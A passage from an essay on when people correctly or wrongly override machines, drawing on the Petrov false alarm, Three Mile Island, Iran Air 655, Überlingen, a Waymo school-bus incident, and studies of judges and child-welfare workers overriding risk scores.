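| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% |

The third row shows the effect of an unreliable new system. If Oko produced such alarms every few months, an attack would be unlikely even with many attacks starting small. The fourth row comes close to Petrov's "50/50", but it requires both a mistaken belief about massive attacks and a risk of war high enough to produce an attack about every three years.

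A real attack would not necessarily have looked massive. Soviet planners worried about a "decapitating" strike on their leaders and command posts, which might need fewer missiles than an attack on the whole arsenal. Bright Star Sound also points out that Petrov could not know the count would stop at five. A launch of hundreds of missiles spread over several minutes would also have begun with one, then two, then five. The small number was therefore weak evidence of a false alarm in the first minute, and it became stronger with each minute that brought no further launches.

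Petrov's 50/50 estimate may describe how he felt more than what he would have calculated. If he meant it literally, probability alone did not justify reporting a false alarm, and the justification has to come from the consequences of each possible error. Confirming a false attack might have helped to start a nuclear war, while dismissing a real one would have delayed a retaliation that could not have stopped the missiles already on their way.

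### How much depended on him

The popular claim that Petrov saved the world is true only if his superiors would have launched missiles had he confirmed the attack. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, thought this likely. Blair (2014) wrote that the Soviet Union had followed the United States in adopting *launch on warning*, a policy of firing based on satellite and radar data before any enemy warhead lands. In a 2000 television interview quoted by Bright Star Sound, Blair said that Soviet leaders would have chosen to strike back if their officers had reported an attack and they had only minutes to respond.

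Declassified documents released by the National Security Archive (2018) provide evidence of the fear that Blair described. They include a speech that Yuri Andropov gave as head of the KGB, which made detecting preparations for a nuclear strike the agency's main objective from 1981. Andropov led the country by the time of the alarm. Other documents in the release confirm that senior figures in the Politburo, the armed forces and the intelligence services feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike in 1983.

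Podvig agrees that Petrov made the right call under stress, but not that he averted a war. On the website of his Russian Nuclear Forces Project, he points to at least three further layers of assessment: the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only the General Staff could have started the procedure for retaliation. Its duty officer would have set up a conference call that probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed that an attack was likely, they could issue a *preliminary command*. This connected the system, which in peacetime could not physically carry out a launch order, so that a separate launch order could get through later.

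The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig attributes this caution to geography and planning. Soviet radars could not detect missiles early enough to leave much time for a decision, so planners in the late 1960s had chosen to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. By 1983 they were moving towards launching while an attack was still under way, but they still required explosions first. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the leadership would have waited only for radar confirmation. Either condition would have prevented a launch in 1983, because there were no missiles for the radars to detect and no explosions.

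Earlier false alarms support Podvig's view. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked. He had not told his superiors, and a simulated Chinese missile attack went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979 operators processed a practice trajectory of an American missile as a real one. Neither alarm triggered the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

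Podvig's account is a better guide than Blair's to what would probably have happened. Blair's evidence is mainly about fear and haste, while Podvig's is mainly about procedures, which he reconstructed partly from the accounts of former Soviet officers and officials. Frightened leaders can depart from procedure, and Podvig accepts that the Soviet system was technically able to launch on warning. But no evidence has emerged that the General Staff considered acting that night, and the popular version would require several groups of people to have abandoned a plan designed for exactly this uncertainty. Podvig told Korducki, for *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025), that nobody would have launched anything on that information.

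Petrov's report could still have mattered. The threshold for a preliminary command was not especially high. The command would also have authorised a reserve command post to order a launch by itself if the post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Confirming the false alarm might have temporarily removed one barrier to war during a very tense autumn. Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or said nothing, and that Petrov did not know either.

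### The alarms of 1979 and 1995

Petrov's main argument would have failed against an American false alarm four years earlier, on 9 November 1979, when screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed an all-out Soviet attack. Early reports blamed a training tape loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) gives a slightly different cause: technicians were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and it somehow fed into the live display. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was turned down for lack of funds.

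The same false picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later CIA director, an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning President Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems showed nothing. (The hour is doubtful. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, puts the start of the alarm shortly before nine in the morning.)

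An officer who reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles would have had good reason to believe this display. Officers exposed the error by checking the display against raw data from the early-warning satellites and contacting the radar stations. Neither source showed an attack. NORAD's officers later said they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start.

A second invented example shows how much such a check can change the odds. Suppose the chance of attack is still 1 in 10,000, 90% of attacks would look massive, and the chance of a false display of a massive attack is also 1 in 10,000. The odds of attack, given such a display, are then 9 to 10. Now suppose the satellites and radars would both be blank in 99% of false alarms but in only one real attack in 1,000. If both are blank, the odds of attack fall to about 1 to 1,100.

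The check was so informative because the fault was in the display computer and could not affect the satellites' data. In June 1980, a failed 46-cent computer chip made NORAD's messages show 2 missiles, then 200, and officers again found no sign of them in the sensor data. In Petrov's case, the misleading signal began at the sensor, so more data from the same satellite was worth less. An independent check required a different instrument or at least a different viewing angle, which the additional Soviet satellite later provided.

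On 25 January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar raised the alarm over a Black Brant XII, a large research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. On radar, its speed, altitude and discarded stages resembled those of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators.

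A single missile was alarming in this case because it might have been the start of a larger attack. Forden and colleagues explain that the rocket crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A warhead exploding high above that path could have blinded the radars before the main attack arrived. They argue that Russian leaders could rule this out because the Oko satellites, which were watching the American missile fields, showed no launches. If so, the system that produced the false alarm of 1983 helped show that the 1995 alarm was also false. This is an inference from the known positions of the satellites, since Russia has never released details.

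President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time used his "nuclear briefcase", the terminal that connects the president to the military leadership. Forden accepts this and describes Russia as briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack. Podvig doubts it. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after. Podvig argues that even if Yeltsin did use it, the leadership could at most have issued the preliminary command under the standard procedure.

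### What one success can support

The 1983 alarm shows that a duty officer can correctly reject a warning even when the system has given it the highest reliability rating and technical checks have found no fault. Petrov did so by judging the warning against what he knew about how a war was supposed to start.

Petrov's one correct override is weak evidence of how often officers would succeed. An officer who recognised only one false alarm in 20 would still have had a 5% chance of recognising this one. Even this weak inference assumes that the case was chosen at random, but people know Petrov's name because he was right.

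The case also provides no information about false overrides, in which a person dismisses a correct warning, since an officer who dismissed every warning would have done just as well that night. A policy of trusting the officer on duty has to work for true warnings as well, and no early-warning officer has ever received a true warning of nuclear attack.

Petrov doubted that the policy would have worked if another officer had been on duty. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, whom the army had taught to give and obey orders, would have reported an attack.

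In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, while all the others recognised the order as a mistake. The episode involved many more officers than Petrov's case, and it suggests that a readiness to distrust the equipment was common. But the centres were all reacting to the same faulty order, so their responses are not thirty separate tests. The episode also doesn't show how many of those officers would have dismissed a genuine order as another malfunction.

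Exercises could help fill the gap. Bright Star Sound quotes a 2008 article in which Blair wrote that American early-warning crews practised almost every day, with three minutes to decide whether signs of an attack were real. Drills that mix simulated attacks with simulated faults can measure both a catch rate and a false-override rate, although a crew that knows it is in a drill does not face the pressure Petrov faced.

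## Accidents in which people overrode a machine that was right

Petrov's override was correct, but wrong overrides are often better documented because accident investigators can compare people's memories with recorded data. The four cases below involve a reactor, a warship, two aircraft and a driverless car. In each, a person acted against a machine that was right about something important, although other parts of the same system were misleading or out of order.

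### Three Mile Island, 1979

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. With nothing to carry its heat away, the water cooling the reactor grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

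Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started two large emergency pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. This was the right response to a leak. About two and a half minutes later an operator, Edward Frederick, shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

Frederick was watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor that normally holds water with a cushion of steam on top. The level was rising fast. Operators had learned never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because without the steam they would struggle to control the pressure and might damage the plant. The high level also seemed to show that the reactor had plenty of water. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, no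 instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel, because the vessel was always full in normal operation.

The leak made the pressurizer level misleading. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam bubbles pushed water out of the vessel and into the pressurizer. The level therefore kept rising while the reactor lost water. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power that opened the relief valve had gone off, and the operators wrongly took this to mean that the valve had closed.

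Other instruments pointed to a leak. Pressure was falling while the water level rose, which the crew had never seen in the plant or in a simulator. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F (141°C), and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But a small leak had kept that pipe close to 200°F for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, thought the higher reading came from heat left over from the valve's brief opening. At 4:11 an alarm signalled that water was collecting at the bottom of the containment building. By then more than 100 alarms had gone off, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

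Someone closed a backup valve at 6:22, though witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was. Frederick at one point testified that the crew did it because they could think of nothing else to try. The operators did not turn the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour. By then, as much as two-thirds of the core had been out of the water and part of it had melted. The NRC estimates that the two million people living around the plant received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. If the operators had left the pumps running, the accident would have been minor. The NRC later told operators of similar reactors to keep emergency injection going until temperature and pressure readings showed that the water was safely below its boiling point.

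### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield which served both civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* describes how the system's computers taped the signals they received, which let investigators later compare the data with the crew's reports. The tapes showed that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off and transmitted a civilian identification code throughout. The crew had told Captain Will Rogers that the aircraft was descending towards the ship at the speed of a fighter.

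Rogers had several reasons to take the aircraft for an Iranian F-14 fighter. It came from an airfield with military aircraft, it was heading towards a ship already in a fight, and it did not answer repeated radio warnings. A crew member had also reported a military identification code, which probably came from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. About 3 minutes and 40 seconds passed between when Rogers first became aware of a possible threat and the decision to fire, according to Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

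There are two explanations for the false report of a descent. The official investigation blamed the crew, who under stress had misread correct data to fit the attack they expected. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* also reports that the crew misinterpreted the altitude, speed and course that Aegis showed for the aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* puts part of the blame on the computer. Aegis first labelled the airliner track 4474. It then merged that track with one from another American ship, USS Sides, relabelled the airliner 4131 and gave the number 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

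On the second account, the crew received a correct answer about the wrong aircraft, so they did not knowingly reject anything. The two explanations could both be true, since a crew that did not expect an attack might have noticed that the answer made no sense. On either account, the display was also at fault. Aegis had the airliner's altitude right, but the ship's large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to compare successive figures on a small screen to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

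David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. His ship's own radar showed it climbing gradually, and his crew detected none of the electronic emissions an F-14 would give off. But he assumed that Aegis was giving Rogers a better picture, and did not pass on his assessment.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe defended Rogers by saying that the captain never got the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft was not joining the attack. This puts the burden of proof on the airliner, which might be reasonable if most aircraft approaching the ship were hostile, but airliners flew over the Gulf every day.

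### Überlingen, 2002

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point over southern Germany. They collided near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people aboard, many of them schoolchildren.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without help from the ground. Each unit sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It uses these replies to estimate how soon the aircraft will meet. If a collision is close, the two units coordinate opposite manoeuvres by radio, and each issues an instruction to its own pilots to climb or descend.

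The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Technicians had switched off part of the system that warned controllers of conflicts, and the main telephone line was down, so controllers in Karlsruhe who had seen the danger could not get through. The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend, and the Boeing's pilots obeyed.

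On the Tupolev, a copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see TCAS instructions, then repeated the order to descend and said the other aircraft was to the right, when it was coming from the left. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller did not register it. Both aircraft were descending when they collided.

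German investigators named the Tupolev crew's decision to go against TCAS as an immediate cause of the accident, along with the controller's late and unsafe instruction. But they found that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The airline's flight manual described following air traffic control as one of the most important protections against collision and TCAS as an additional aid. International guidance covered how pilots should respond to TCAS but was unclear about what to do if a controller ordered the opposite. A crew trained on that manual had good reason to believe the controller, who could see the surrounding traffic on radar and had spoken first.

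In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets common rules for aviation, ruled that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even when it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the TCAS instruction. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

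The rule would make sense even if controllers were as good as TCAS at resolving conflicts, because both crews must follow the same solution. The aircraft would have passed safely with the Tupolev either above or below, but when one crew rejects its half of an agreed manoeuvre, it becomes dangerous for the other crew to follow theirs. The controller had information about both aircraft, but did not know that the two TCAS units had already coordinated a solution.

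### Austin, 2026

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so state law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty driverless car operated by Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus and then passed it. After the car stopped, three other vehicles passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The car sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still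 out, and one more vehicle followed. Nobody was hurt.

Remote agents of this kind supply a fact or a suggestion but do not drive, and the software decides what to do with what they supply. Waymo told a Senate inquiry that its cars can reject an agent's suggestion. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt how well this works, since the car went ahead even though its own cameras had given it grounds to stop. The agent's answer wrongly overrode the decision to stop, and the car accepted it.

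The NTSB has not said what the agent could see or why the agent answered "No". Passing traffic may have blocked the agent's view, and seeing other drivers go past may have led the agent to think the bus was not loading. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. Waymo's average one-way delay for agents in the United States is 150 milliseconds. That could hardly explain the error by itself, because the bus was standing still with its signals on. Markey's office also criticises Waymo for using agents abroad who do not need a US driving licence, but this agent was in Michigan.

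The investigation is still open. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it was expected to take 12 to 14 months, which would end it in early 2027. The NTSB has since added another incident, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

In many of the other incidents, the software was at fault. Waymo explained the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The cars have a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way. Waymo linked 12 citations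 to this fault and installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

The fix may not have been enough. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the regulator was reviewing the fix because most of the violations came after Waymo said it was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

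A witness on the street could not have told the software fault from the agent's mistake, because in both cases a car stopped for a bus and then drove past it. Only the record of the question and answer shows that a person was involved on 12 January, and we cannot tell from it what the car would have done if the agent had never replied.

### Why these overrides failed

To override a machine well, a person needs evidence that isn't affected by the machine's faults, a correct understanding of how the system works, and enough time to use both. When the evidence is uncertain, it also helps to choose a reversible action.

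| | Independent evidence | Understanding of the system | Time to decide | Action easier to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Available, but it supported the machine | Wrong about what the pressurizer level meant | More than an hour before serious core damage | Leaving the pumps on |
| Iran Air 655 | Available on another ship, which did not share it | Unaware that the track number had changed | Under 4 minutes | Holding fire |
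| Überlingen | The controller's radar | Unaware that the other crew had the opposite instruction | 36 seconds from the TCAS instruction to the collision | Neither |
| Austin | None known | Unknown | No fixed limit | Waiting |

Independent evidence was often available. At Three Mile Island, thermometers and an alarm in the same building provided it, but the operators explained it away. The pressurizer level gauge and the pressure gauge were separate devices, but the same leak affected both readings. The emergency pumps were responding to the leak, which lowered the pressure but also raised the level, so the gauge Frederick trusted misled him.

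The Tupolev crew had the strongest claim to independent evidence, since the controller's radar was separate from TCAS. But the radar could confirm only that the two aircraft were about to collide, which TCAS had also detected. The controller and TCAS gave conflicting instructions about whether to climb or descend, and the radar could not show which was right.

In each of the three older cases, people misunderstood something specific about the system. The operators did not know that the pressurizer could fill while the reactor emptied, Rogers did not know that 4474 was now a different aircraft, and the Tupolev crew acted as if their TCAS instruction concerned only their own aircraft. More attention or caution in general would not have corrected any of these beliefs, and more caution would probably have made Frederick even keener to keep the pressurizer from filling.

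Lack of time can explain only some of these accidents. The Tupolev crew had 36 seconds and Rogers had a few minutes, and both might have decided better with more time. But the operators at Three Mile Island had well over an hour to turn the pumps back up, and they interpreted each new sign in light of their first explanation. The car in Austin could have stayed where it was until the bus moved off.

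Reversibility is the clearest guide in the Austin case. If passing a loading school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting behind one that has finished loading, the agent should answer "No" only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 1 in 1,000. An agent with a poor view could never be that sure, so "I can't tell" would have been the right answer if the system allowed it.

It gives less help when both actions can do lasting harm. Rogers could have held fire and still fired later, but only until the aircraft was close enough to attack, and he believed that moment was near. Over Überlingen there was no safe default, which is a good reason to settle in advance whom to obey. At Three Mile Island, cutting the flow was easy to reverse, but nobody reconsidered the decision until the core was badly damaged.

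### Do accident files make people look worse than they are?

A defender of human control can object that these cases are a biased sample, because investigators write reports when something goes wrong. When a pilot rejects a faulty instruction and lands safely, there is usually no report, so accident files will contain many wrong overrides and few correct ones.

The objection is right, and the effect can be extreme. Suppose an airline's pilots override its automation 1,000 times a year and are right 990 times. If five of the ten wrong overrides cause accidents, the accident files will contain five wrong overrides and no correct ones. Suppose a second airline's pilots override only 20 times a year, are wrong ten times, and also cause five accidents. Its files would look the same, although the first airline's pilots are right 99% of the time and the second's 50%.

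Accident files leave out the times pilots intervened successfully, but aviation has some data on these. In 2013 a working group of American regulators and airline industry experts reported that pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about one flight in five, based on reports from cockpit observers on ordinary flights. NASA researchers later multiplied that share by the number of airline flights over ten years and divided the result by the number of accidents attributed to human error. This gave about 157,000 successful interventions for each such accident.

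That number is good evidence that pilots routinely deal with things the designers did not manage to automate, but it is much weaker evidence about overrides. Many malfunctions are minor, and in many others the pilots respond to a warning by working through a checklist, so they are following the machine's output. Some malfunctions would not have caused an accident even without the pilots' help, because aircraft have backup systems. A flight can also count as a success if the pilots made a malfunction worse but still landed safely.

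Wrong overrides that do no harm go largely unnoticed, which biases the record in the machine's favour. In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. As at Three Mile Island, the operators saw the pressurizer level rise and shut off the emergency injection. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but no warning had reached the operators at Three Mile Island by March 1979.

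In January 2001, 17 months before the Überlingen collision, a Japan Airlines captain followed a controller's mistaken order to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. The crew of a second Japan Airlines aircraft obeyed TCAS and descended towards the first. The two aircraft, with 677 people on board, narrowly missed each other, and the violent last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 people. The international rules had still not changed when the same conflict of instructions arose at Überlingen.

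Accident files also include disasters in which people accepted an output they should have rejected, as when Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Even in accidents where the override was wrong, some people judged correctly but did not prevail, including Carlson on the Sides and the copilot on the Tupolev.

The four cases are therefore not reliable evidence of how often people wrongly override machines, but they are much better evidence of how it happens. Investigators' findings that a display hid an altitude, or that a manual ranked TCAS below the controller, do not depend on how many uneventful flights or watches went unrecorded.

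Of the four incidents, the one in Austin is least affected by the bias towards disasters, because the bus had cameras that film any vehicle passing its stop arms, whether or not anyone is hurt. They filmed five human drivers as well as the Waymo car. But they film only cars that pass, so they record nothing when an agent answers "Yes" and the car waits, whether that answer is correct or is wrong because the bus has switched its signals off.

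Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. The roughly two dozen violations counted in Austin by then look rare in comparison, but the figure does not include how many of those encounters involved an agent, or how often the agent was right. Waymo could probably calculate a catch rate and a false-override rate by comparing its agents' answers with the video. All seven driverless-vehicle companies that Markey's office questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose even how often their agents step in.

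## How people fare when they override risk scores and forecasts

Accident reports show how an override can go wrong. Courts, welfare offices and companies have better evidence of how often overrides go wrong, because their staff handle thousands of similar cases, each with a score or forecast they can follow or reject.

In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which a person should override a formula's prediction. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* explains that the clinician can confidently override the formula because the broken leg is an objective fact that almost guarantees the man will stay at home, and the formula did not account for it. Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely know anything so clear about a patient, and so should rarely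 disregard a valid statistical prediction.

Later research on unaided judgment supports Meehl. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* cites a count of 136 studies from many fields, of which at most 5% found clinicians' informal predictions more accurate than statistical ones. Because that count compares people with formulas, it does not show how well people do when they see the formula's answer and can correct it.

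### Why people find too many broken legs

Suppose the formula gives the man an 80% chance of going to the cinema, or odds of 4 to 1. Under the override condition, a new fact justifies predicting that he will stay at home only if it is more than four times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go. A broken leg easily passes that test. A bad mood might be twice as common among those who stay at home, which would lower the chance of his going to 67%. The clinician should then be less sure of the prediction but not reverse it.

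People who override a risk score can err by counting a fact twice. A judge who detains someone because of three earlier arrests may be reacting to information that has already raised the person's score. People can also give a vivid fact too much weight. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges did this with the current charge. They were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants as high-risk when it was serious.

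An official who considers more details is also more likely to find one that looks decisive but isn't. If each of 20 unrelated details has a 5% chance of misleading the official in this way, at least one will do so in 64% of cases, even if only one case in a hundred contains a fact that really justifies an override.

People may not learn from experience when their overrides are mistaken. For example, a judge who overrides a risk score to detain a defendant as a special case never finds out whether that person would have come back to court.

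### Bail judges against the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided that problem. They studied 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States who decided which defendants to release before trial. For each defendant, an algorithm gave the judge two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases.

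Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of the 37,855 cases. They detained 12% of the people the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

A strict judge who releases only the safest defendants will see less misconduct than a lenient judge who is equally good at judging risk, so comparing defendants' misconduct rates directly would be unfair to the lenient judge. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate with what it would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Any difference then comes from which people the judge released rather than how many.

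Some of the people in that lowest-scoring 80% were in jail, where they could not miss court or commit a new offence outside, so the researchers could not observe what they would have done if released. The judges' rotating shifts help with this problem, because they made the assignment of judges close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, once the researchers had adjusted for the shift.

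Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released must be close to the rate for everyone below that score. For each cutoff on the risk score, the researchers plotted judges' release rates against the misconduct rates of the people those judges released. They then extended the fitted line to the point where a judge would release everyone. They estimated a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm would have released.

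The difference between those two figures is small, so the algorithm was not an especially powerful predictor. Most judges still did worse:

| Result | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Extra misconduct compared with the algorithm at the same release rate | 2.4 percentage points | 0.5 |
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% | 6.1 points |
| Judges who did worse than releasing the same share at random | 69% | 14.1 points |

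The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm.

The judges' choices look even stranger when set against the estimate for all defendants. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those people missed court or were arrested again. If 14.7% of all defendants would have done so, the rate among the people in jail would have been only about 9%. On these estimates, judges were detaining people who were safer on average than those they released. (Releasing everyone would still have increased the number of incidents, from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.)

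The average harm from overrides is fairly certain, but the share of judges who did worse than chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of them. The finding that 90% did worse than the algorithm held up better. At least 87% still did worse when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumptions most favourable to the judges about everyone else. A more sophisticated algorithm built from the same information would have beaten 95% of the judges.

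### What set the better judges apart

The better judges' results reflected more than luck. Among the 54 judges with enough cases to check, performance in the first half of a judge's cases had a correlation of 0.64 with performance in the second half, after allowing for statistical noise.

People in the better group did not override less often than the others. Years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation and having a law degree made no clear difference to who was in that group. Only a background in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

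To find the source of the difference, the researchers modeled each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. So the two groups used the algorithm's information in much the same way, and the difference came from how they used everything else they knew.

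Much of that other information was in a written report that judges normally read before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult and people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, even though both the charge and the aggravating factors predicted misconduct.

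The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After handling the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released fewer defendants over the next four shifts. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

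These findings are only suggestive, because no experiment varied what the judges looked at. The grouping is also rough, because estimates for individual judges were so noisy that Angelova and colleagues put anyone with more than a 10% chance of beating the algorithm in the better group. As a group, those judges lowered misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, while the others raised it by 3.5 points. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would struggle to identify them with confidence.

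The algorithm would also need checking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known American risk score, misclassified defendants more often than judges did in one comparison and was unnecessarily harsh. The first randomised field trial of such a tool in court tested the same score. Judges who saw it followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it.

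### Call workers and a faulty risk score

A software fault in Pennsylvania let researchers see what experienced staff do when a score is known to be wrong. In 2016 Allegheny County introduced a tool for workers on its child-welfare hotline, who decide which calls to send for investigation. The tool scores each case from 1 to 20 and flags those in which a child is especially likely to be removed from home. A worker needs a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case without investigation.

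For some families, the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too low or, less often, too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the actions they had taken.

Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation, compared with about 30% of the rest. The county offered the family services in more than half of the underestimated cases that workers sent on, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

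The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Workers sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation but only 57% of those flagged by mistake, so they overrode about a third of all flags and 43% of the mistaken ones. Using 43% as *h* and a third as *f* gives a ratio of only about 1.3, and overrides would then reduce errors only if more than about 44% of flags were mistaken. But this understates the workers' skill, because the tool can calculate a score correctly and still flag a family that does not need investigating.

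In a follow-up also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova allowed for differences between workers, months and types of allegation. They again found that workers caught scores that were too low. But their data included only 41 mistaken flags, few enough for a nine-point difference to arise by chance. They also found signs that a mistaken flag made an investigation more likely than no flag, and that those investigations less often led to services. So workers may have resisted some mistaken flags and followed others.

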